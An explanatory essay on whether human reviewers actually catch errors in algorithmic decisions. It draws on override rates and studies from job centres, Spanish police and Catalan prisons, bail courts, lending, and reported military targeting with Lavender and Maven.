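The disciplinary records could show whether staff got into trouble for departing from a forecast. To estimate how often staff caught forecasts that were too short, researchers would also need a sample of patients with such forecasts and a count of how many had their coverage extended before anyone appealed.

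### Job centres, police and prisons

The published figures for three European public services show how often staff changed the software's result, but not how often they changed a wrong one.

The lowest override rate comes from the Polish job centres that used software to categorize unemployed people. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the category for fewer than 1% of people. Clerks had too little time to consider individual cases and feared trouble with their supervisors, which fits the EDPS's account of managers who discouraged or banned overrides.

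The ceiling this puts on the catch rate depends on how often the program was wrong. That would be hard to establish, because people can reasonably disagree about how much help someone needs to find a job. Still, the clerks' reasons for leaving the category unchanged had little to do with whether it was right.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him. An officer fills in a questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give the woman. Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, wrote in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 per cent of cases, and Spanish officials gave the *New York Times* the same figure in 2024.

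Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so all the changes in the remaining 5 per cent were increases. This rule prevents them from correcting scores that were too high, and the share of too-low scores they catch is unknown. Counting later attacks wouldn't easily reveal that share, because raising a woman's level also gives her protection that may prevent an attack.

In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of events such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. A member of staff must validate the rating, and validators' ratings reportedly matched the software's in at least 95 per cent of cases. The share of the software's wrong ratings that validators catch is unknown here too.

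RisCanvi has a sensitivity of 77 per cent, which means that 77 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend had a medium or high rating. The figure doesn't show what share of prisoners with such a rating reoffended, or what share of the ratings were right. A page by AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, misdescribes the figure.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffended, and RisCanvi had rated 77 of them medium or high risk and 23 low. Suppose it had also rated 350 of the other 900 medium or high. Then only 77 of the 427 people rated medium or high, or 18 per cent, reoffended. With a match rate of 95 per cent, the validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings. Those 50 could include all 23 reoffenders rated low, or none of them.

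Override rates may also understate how much the staff in these three services influenced the result. Unlike Cigna's doctors, they entered many of the answers that the software used to calculate it. A police officer who believes a woman is in danger can answer a doubtful question on the form in the way that raises her score, and then has no reason to change the result. That officer would appear in the statistics as agreeing with the software, and so would a colleague who filled in the form carelessly and accepted the score.

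## Do judges follow risk scores?

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial first sees a risk score and a recommendation. Police and prison staff in Spain kept their software's rating in about 95 per cent of cases, but judges in one large American city went against the software's recommendation in 18 per cent of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended jail. Judges are therefore the main counterexample to the idea that human reviewers passively accept what software recommends. However, most judges in that city made worse decisions than the software would have made alone.

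### From a checklist to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail, or order detention. A *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Researchers call either event pretrial misconduct.

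Most risk-scoring tools are simple. The one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 was a checklist. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

Turning a risk score into a recommendation requires a policy choice about how much risk justifies money bail or jail. From June 2011, a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score, which covered 90 per cent of defendants. Judges had previously granted such release to only 32 per cent. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing habits would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points, instead of fewer than 14. A judge who overrides a recommendation may therefore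 accept the estimate of risk and disagree only about how much risk is tolerable.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where every defendant gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, which is the case for 16 per cent of defendants. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with check-ins. The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also includes details the software does not use, such as a description of the charge or a court officer's note that the defendant seems mentally ill.

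Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 of these cases. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. In a thousand typical cases, they would release about 85 people whom the software recommended detaining and detain about 100 whom it recommended releasing. Some of those 100 would be in jail because they could not pay bail, which the researchers count as detention. The judges did take the recommendations into account, since their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

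Counting misconduct would not show whether the overrides helped, because a judge who releases hardly anyone will see little of it, and nobody knows what the people in jail would have done outside. Angelova and her coauthors dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the software at the same release rate. When a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores instead. Any difference from the actual misconduct comes from her choosing different people, and it shows whether she chose better or worse than the software.

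The second problem remains, because this judge has jailed some of the 80 people the software would release. The court's rota helps because it assigns people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so all the judges see similar defendants. If one lenient judge releases nearly everyone up to a certain score, the researchers can see how that whole group behaves when free. Where no judge had released a whole group, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of scores to get a benchmark for every judge, and corrected for chance variation in small numbers of cases.

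The software did better than an estimated 90 per cent of the judges and worse than the other 10 per cent. Angelova and colleagues give the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to over 95 per cent.

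The researchers also estimate that if the court had released everyone, 14.7 per cent would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the defendants whom judges actually released, 15.9 per cent did. If both figures were exact, the jailed defendants would have been less likely to miss court or be arrested than the released ones. The 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so chance could explain the gap, but there is little sign here that judges picked out the higher-risk defendants.

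Aims other than low misconduct don't seem to explain the judges' poor results. The law in this city allows judges to consider only misconduct, though they might still worry more about violence than about missed court dates. When Angelova and her coauthors weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the software. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the software would have, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a concern for fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results.

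### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode about as often as the rest, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, political party and a law degree made no statistically significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, though with only 62 judges this is weak evidence. Skill was fairly stable, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict those in the second half.

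The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the software lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from the court officer. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on the defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

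The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, and this did not detectably reduce misconduct. Other research has also found that judges give too much weight to whatever stands out. According to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that bail judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

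An auditor with only the override rate could not tell these two groups of judges apart. Most of the judges in this city meant well, read the report and exercised judgment. Even so, they seem to have left more mistakes than the software alone would have made, as Jonas did when he rejected files at random, and the checklist would mostly have served defendants better.

### Why a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

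Kentucky judges set bail by phone. A court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law required the officer to mention the defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional. The law also added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

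Because the checklist itself stayed the same, Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to compare the change in release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation in their favour, with the change among high-risk defendants, who did not. Release rose by about 50 per cent in the first group relative to the second. The rise was around 40 per cent when she compared only people with slightly fewer than 14 points and people with 14 or slightly more.

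Part of that rise could have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before and now had to hear it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line to the recommendation alone. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these people's scores, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

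Albright explains this in terms of blame. The public sees a judge's mistake when someone she released commits a crime, but nobody can show that she was wrong to jail someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release makes release less risky for her because she can share the blame for a mistaken release with whoever wrote the recommendation.

Albright's results show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but not that blame was the reason. Judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because agreeing saved them from giving a reason. Her direct evidence on blame consists of anecdotes, such as that of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail, against the risk assessment, for a defendant who then killed someone. Blame is still a plausible part of the explanation,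 and would matter in many other jobs.

Even when the recommendation had its strongest effect, judges often departed from it. If low- and moderate-risk defendants had started near the general rate of 32 per cent for release without money bail, an increase of half would have brought them to about 48 per cent. Judges would still have demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

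*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the law clearly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people who left jail. Both changes shrank as judges returned to their old habits. According to figures from her study reported by The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the start of 2016.

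The judges' return to their habits is the opposite of de facto removal, but it doesn't show that they had become better at spotting the software's errors. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased along with the releases, and that the law had not changed racial disparities. Judges who went back to money bail may have prevented some of that misconduct by keeping more people in jail, a different trade-off that doesn't require more accurate judgments of risk.

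### The trial in Dane County

The studies from Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city rely on legal and scheduling circumstances that the researchers did not arrange. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on nine factors from a defendant's age and criminal record. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first randomized trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. Court staff calculated the score for every defendant but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

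The first analysis covered 1,891 people, split almost evenly into a group with scores and a group without. The judge released 705 people in each group on a signature alone, and set similar numbers of small and large cash bonds in both. The score did not noticeably change how many people missed court or committed new crimes. Imai and his coauthors found what they call only suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

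Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in this Dane County trial followed the PSA's recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Decisions agreed with the scores to a similar extent when the judge had not seen them, so the 70 per cent figure does not show that the software decided most cases. Most of the agreement would probably have happened anyway, and outcomes would have been about the same without the score.

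Judges may have been sensible to ignore the score. In a later analysis of the trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with decisions that judges made without them. The PSA misclassified more people than the judges did and recommended cash bail too often. This is nearly the opposite of the result from the mid-Atlantic city. The two studies involved different tools, judges and statistical methods, so the finding that most judges do worse than software may not hold in other courts.

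Other judges have paid little attention to risk scores, but no experiment tested whether they were right to do so. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites Christin's fieldwork in a southern county, where judges saw the scores as a form of supervision that eroded their professional skill, and effectively ignored the scores. Albright cites Christin and a 2023 study by Pruss as evidence of a gap between how courts are supposed to use algorithms and how they actually do.

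### Do time, elections or tenure keep judges independent?

Judges might have kept their discretion because they answer to the public, because they are hard to dismiss, or because they have more time for each case than a benefits clerk. The last explanation fits the evidence badly. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. Kentucky's judges spent a few minutes on each case, by phone. In the four large urban courts where Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, people who worked there said hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five.

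That is far longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a PxDx denial, and a judge can read a short report in five minutes. But it is close to the time Cigna allotted to some of Debby Day's cases, where, by her account, some doctors stopped checking. Esthappan found that judges cited scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions when they were under pressure from heavy caseloads, the law and public opinion. Lack of time may therefore change what a judge uses a score for without making her follow it.

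Public accountability seems to make judges follow the software more, whereas the explanation requires it to protect their independent judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly after the election, and misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's account of blame, since voters may hear about a crime by someone a judge released against the recommendation, but they rarely hear about someone who was jailed needlessly.

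Tenure is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kentucky elects its trial judges to eight-year terms, and Virginia's legislature appoints them for eight years (American Constitution Society, 2018). In both states, the influence of a risk tool declined over time. (Virginia's tool recommended alternatives to prison at sentencing.) A long term gives a judge more freedom to disregard the tool, and the contrast with Polish job-centre clerks, who feared their supervisors, suggests that tenure may matter. But these studies don't compare secure and insecure judges who use the same tool.

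Albright mentions that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. This may mean that the agency's staff followed the software more closely than judges do, but its risk predictions changed at the same time, so the fall could have another cause.

The ease of overriding may matter more than any of the three. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could depart from a recommendation for any reason, and those in Kentucky needed only a few words to do so. Overriding was harder for call workers in Allegheny County and for clerks in some Polish job centres. These workplaces differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. A court system could test whether ease matters by requiring a written justification from some judges and not from others, and comparing how often each group overrides and how well the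 people it releases behave.

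## Do loan officers overrule credit scores?

Kentucky judges could override a recommendation with a few words, but American banks make it harder for loan officers to override a credit score, partly because bank supervisors have long regarded frequent overrides as a warning sign. A bank's low override rate may therefore reflect what managers want, whether or not officers are still thinking about their cases. Officers can also influence a loan decision in ways that nobody counts as an override.

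### How a score becomes a decision

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to fall behind on a loan. To build one, a lender compares past customers who repaid with those who didn't, and looks for facts that separate the two groups, such as missed payments, current debts or years with the same employer. Each fact earns an applicant points, and the total is the score.

The bank then chooses a cutoff score, grants credit to applicants at or above it, and refuses the rest. Suppose a bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default. If the chance of default is *p*, the expected profit is 100(1−p) − 900p, or 100 − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below 10 per cent. This bank would set its cutoff at the score where about one borrower in ten defaults. Some banks also have a person look at applications that score within a set band, according to *Scoring and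 Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a 2007 manual for examiners at the FDIC, a US bank supervisor.

A loan officer makes a *high-side override* by refusing an applicant who scores above the cutoff, and a *low-side override* by accepting one who scores below it. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a guide from the compliance company Asurity, also counts changes to a loan's terms alone, such as charging a lower interest rate than the algorithm set.

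A bank can check its low-side overrides because it eventually learns who repaid. If an officer accepts 100 applicants with a 15 per cent risk of default and only eight default, she probably chose well, and the bank in the example makes $2,000 on applicants it would have refused based on their scores alone. The bank can't check high-side overrides this way because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, just as no one learns what the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have done if released.

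### Why supervisors want few overrides

In a May 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (OCC 1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the national banks it supervises to review reports on how their overrides performed. It listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found. The FDIC manual tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with overrides if the score predicts losses well, and warns that a high volume of them "is equivalent to having no cut-off score". Examiners check the number and types of overrides, whether managers read the reports, and whether overrides affect loan quality. The manual does accept a temporary rise in overrides while staff learn to trust a new system.

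Supervisors have two good reasons for this. The first is that officers may discriminate by finding excuses for some applicants and not for others. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements from bankers, researchers and consumer advocates, Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender's overrides favoured non-minority applicants. Kevin Stein, of a group that campaigned for fairer lending in California, wanted senior staff to make these decisions and record their reasons in the file.

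The other reason is that frequent overrides may point to a bad score. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo, a large mortgage lender, wrote in the same collection that overrides are most common when a score leaves out important risk factors, so a high rate may mean the bank should redevelop the score. If it does, the officers' disagreement will have improved thousands of later decisions, and they will override less often because the new score includes the factors they were right to consider.

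This caution could become a limit on overrides. A question-and-answer page on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, confirmed a rumour that examiners, at least at the OCC, looked for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10 per cent of scores, though the page said this figure was not in the written procedures. Another BankersOnline article advised lenders to stop overrides altogether, on the grounds that a system that works should not need them. If officers may override 10 per cent of scores but see good reason to override 15 per cent, they have to leave the score's decision in place in a third of those cases.

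The 10 per cent limit is a rumour, and there seems to be no published figure for how often a bank's officers override credit scores. Without one, nobody can calculate the largest share of errors that officers could be catching.

Some lenders give refused applicants a second review. Stein complained that these reviews could be "more theoretical than real" and merely confirm the refusal, though he gave no count. Stanley Longhofer, an economist who contributed to the same collection, suggested two reasons why lenders might be unwilling to reverse a score, neither related to whether the applicant would repay. Reviewing a file properly takes effort, and the investors who buy mortgages from lenders may not want a loan that the model has rejected.

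In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's earlier bulletin, along with later guidance on models, and announced a replacement shared with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. Banks may become less strict about overrides as a result, but many have their own reasons for keeping them rare.

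### Changing the inputs until the score passes

A loan officer who can change an applicant's score doesn't have to overrule it to approve the loan. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost 250,000 consumer loan applications. The scores used only *hard information*, facts that an officer can enter as numbers or fixed categories, which should have left no room for the officer's impression of the customer. The officers' pay depended on how much they lent.

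If an applicant falls two points short of the cutoff, the loan officer could enter slightly lower living costs and run the calculation again. If that isn't enough, she could try a higher figure for savings. In a 2013 version of the study, Berg and colleagues found that officers made repeated attempts to get loans over the cutoff. They compared applications on either side of the cutoff and looked at what happened when it changed. Both comparisons suggested that the cutoff caused the extra attempts.

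Loans with more attempts behind them were more likely to default, which fits manipulation better than honest correction of typing errors. Honest correction could also have produced repeated attempts, because people tend to recheck results they don't like. Officers may have corrected errors when an applicant failed and never noticed them when one passed.

An auditor who looked only at overrides would have missed this, because every approved loan had a passing score and the officers would have appeared to agree completely with the software. Spanish police officers can influence a score in the same way, perhaps for good reasons, but the loan officers' changes seem to have made decisions worse. They also made the software less reliable, since even a sound formula gives a wrong score when its inputs are false.

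American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* reported regulators' warning that a bank could violate fair-lending rules if its staff helped one applicant improve his qualifications before entering the data but didn't help another. Limiting overrides would not prevent this, and it might encourage officers to influence scores through the data they enter instead.

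Pay probably explains much of the officers' behaviour. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines an experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The approval rate rose by 31 per cent, loan size by 15 per cent and the default rate by 28 per cent. The officers also gained more influence over approvals, so in a bank that pays by volume, more human judgment can mean more bad loans.

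### An experiment with a slider

Officers may do better when a lender lets them disagree openly. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network trained on past cases predicted whether each customer would pay late. The platform turned the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line, the most the customer should owe.

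The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider that started at the recommended amount. The instructions invited lenders to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. Both groups could lend more or less than recommended, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The data covered close to 500,000 borrowers, and the researchers compared how each group's lending and results changed after the slider was introduced.

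Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18 per cent more than the others did. This suggests, more strongly than the comparison between courts and job centres, that people disagree with software more when disagreeing is easy. The lenders moved credit between customers without extending more overall, and their increases were larger than their cuts.

Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the comparison group. But the reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For firms that had either, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it, probably because the network could already use public data on those firms. For the others, lenders probably had information that the network lacked.

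Lenders also moved the slider to win business. Where several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider had worse credit risk but a larger increase in future sales orders. These overrides did harm if we count only late payments as errors, but a supplier might reasonably accept some in exchange for more sales. Costello and her coauthors point out that humans may weigh several aims, while the model optimizes for only one.

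The experiment was short and covered only credit between businesses, so mortgage officers at banks might behave differently. It also measured lenders' whole portfolios, which shows whether extra discretion helped on average but not how many of the network's mistakes a lender caught. The paper discloses that one of the researchers served on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Where officers help and where they don't

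*Rise of the Machines* (2024), another randomized experiment, compared algorithmic and human decisions on car loans and found 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates with the algorithm. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complicated ones. Bands around a cutoff are meant to send difficult cases to a person, who may decide them less well than the algorithm would.

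This looks like the opposite of the slider result, where people helped most with the borrowers who were hardest to assess. But a loan can be difficult because the terms are complicated or because the data leave something out, and a person has an advantage only when the data leave out something she knows. The humans in the car-loan experiment also fell further behind at thresholds where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, much as Berg and colleagues would have predicted.

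More recent evidence from small-business lending supports this explanation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender whose officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they used soft information, which is hard to reduce to a number. Slides for a *Discussion* of the paper give examples from the officers' written comments, such as a firm's prospects, support from the owner's family and the story behind a lawsuit. Officers added less when they had conflicting interests or cognitive problems.

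Telling officers to question the software may help too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

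### From the loan officer to automatic approval

The OCC wrote in 1997 that the first credit scoring models were more than 50 years old. Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* (2023) credits Bill Fair and Earl Isaac with creating the first modern scoring system in 1958. The first FICO score, named after their company, followed in 1989. Mortgage lenders began to use scores widely in the mid-1990s. By 2003 many also used programs such as Desktop Underwriter from Fannie Mae and Loan Prospector from Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

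Longhofer described how such programs sort applications into "yes", "no" and "maybe". Lenders almost always approve the "yes" group, and an underwriter, the employee who judges the risk, concentrates on the "maybe" group. Better models move more applications from "maybe" to "yes", so the underwriter can lose most of her influence without becoming less willing to disagree. Longhofer thought "override" was the wrong word for her decisions on the "maybe" applications, since the program was never supposed to decide them.

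It is not known whether overrides had become rare before lenders allowed approval without an officer. Answering this would require override rates from the same lender for the years before the change, and none seem to be in print. Supervisors' warnings suggest that overrides and approval without an officer overlapped. In its manual in 2007, the FDIC discussed banks that based credit card decisions on the score alone, while still cautioning other banks against too many overrides.

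The lender that Chen and colleagues studied, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, followed a different order. According to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 until mid-2023, when the company brought the officers back. Officers had no AI recommendations to overrule until then, so there was no earlier period in which they gradually stopped overriding them.

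## Do military officers check the targets that software proposes?

No army seems to have published how often its officers reject the targets that software proposes, or how many wrong ones they catch. Israeli intelligence officers say they checked almost nothing, which the Israeli military denies. The only other evidence comes from leaks from a Pentagon inquiry into an American strike that hit a school in Iran. A lender learns within a few years which of its borrowers repaid, but an army that bombs a house at night may never learn whether the man inside was a fighter, so officers can keep approving wrong targets without finding out.

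### From data to strike

Soldiers call the steps between detecting a target and destroying it the *kill chain*. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, gives a detailed account of how software fits into one. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. They described Lavender, a program that proposes people to kill. (Another program, the Gospel, proposes buildings.)

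According to these officers, Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The military trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find other people with similar traits. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, which doesn't mention Lavender by name, suggests traits that a program like this could use, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The military chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

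An officer then approves the name. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alert a targeting officer when the person enters his family's home. Officers choose a bomb and compare the number of civilians they expect to kill with the number their orders allow, and the air force strikes.

Only the officer who approves the name has to ask whether the person is a militant. The officers told Abraham that nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind a score or find out why Lavender had picked that person. The alert that tells the targeting officer a marked man has come home doesn't help her judge whether he belongs on the list. Officers also had a software estimate of the number of civilians in the house, but Abraham's sources called it inaccurate. If the first officer approves the wrong man, the later steps are unlikely to correct the mistake.

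### Twenty seconds per target

At first Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The officers say the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking each person. Four of them said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people.

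If a tenth of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were mistakes, it wrongly marked 3,700. The real number could be higher. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the military lowered the threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured from a sample at one threshold may understate the errors among people added by a lower threshold.

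The only remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he judged this by the target's voice, spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but according to B., most of the people it wrongly marked were men. Typically, a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If B.'s account is accurate, the officer could not catch these errors, however carefully he listened.

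At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift and all 37,000 in 26 shifts. At ten minutes per name, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which would require 26 officers working eight hours every day for a month. A month is roughly the time between the approval of Lavender's lists and the truce in late November. At an hour per name, finishing in the same month would require about 154 officers.

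B.'s workload supports a similar conclusion. If "dozens" means 50 names, he spent about 17 minutes a day on them. Ten minutes each would have taken him a little over eight hours, which he could have done in a full day's work.

Ten minutes might not have been enough to check a name. Before the war, approving such a target meant cross-checking evidence of the person's rank, finding his home and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. If that took one officer a day per name, the army would have needed more than 1,200 officers who could assess intelligence, working for a month. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told the news site Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That may well be true of the old procedure, but an army fighting a major war could probably have found 26 people to do ten-minute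 checks.

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The IDF says officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and it denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

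The IDF's denial that it uses predictive software is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants and ranks the results. He too stressed that people make the final decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

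The two accounts of human review may be compatible, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. If the directives still required an independent examination and officers skipped it, the review was removed in practice but not on paper. If the army dropped the requirement for low-ranking targets, as the officers say, it formally removed most of the review and kept only the signature. The orders that officers received in October 2023 could show which happened, but they are not public.

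Nobody outside the military has been able to check the officers' account either. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote that Fortune magazine could not verify it because none of the sources is named. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. The Guardian's report does not independently confirm the account because it relied on the same six people.

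Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds appears to come from one man's description of his own routine. Later articles, including one in +972 itself, attribute the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in general.

### Who set the pace?

+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* argues that commanders were responsible for the pace at which Lavender produced names, although one reading of the account above is that it produced them faster than people could check them, and the officers gave up. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that people decide how an army uses such systems, and Meyer says people also decide how much oversight it applies.

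Much of what the officers told Abraham supports this view. In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and the list held a few dozen names. After the attack of 7 October it extended this policy to every member of Hamas' armed wing, and the list grew to tens of thousands. B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. A third argued that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time.

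Commanders could also slow the campaign down by lowering the limit on civilian deaths. According to B., the army at first let officers kill up to 15 civilians for each junior militant. After about a week it lowered the limit to five, which made attacks much harder because whole families were often at home. It later raised the limit again.

Still, commanders could hardly have chosen to attack tens of thousands of junior militants without the software. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked these men before the war and didn't know who they were. Lavender made the long list possible but set no deadline for working through it, so The Conversation seems to go too far when it argues that producing targets on an industrial scale "displaces humans by default" from the decision.

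### The American campaign in Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers worked at great speed with Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. When someone detects a threat, it takes account of the available forces and gives the commander a choice of responses. At the time of the war, users could question Maven in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon was planning to replace Claude because Anthropic demanded that the military not use it for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens, and the Pentagon objected to that demand.

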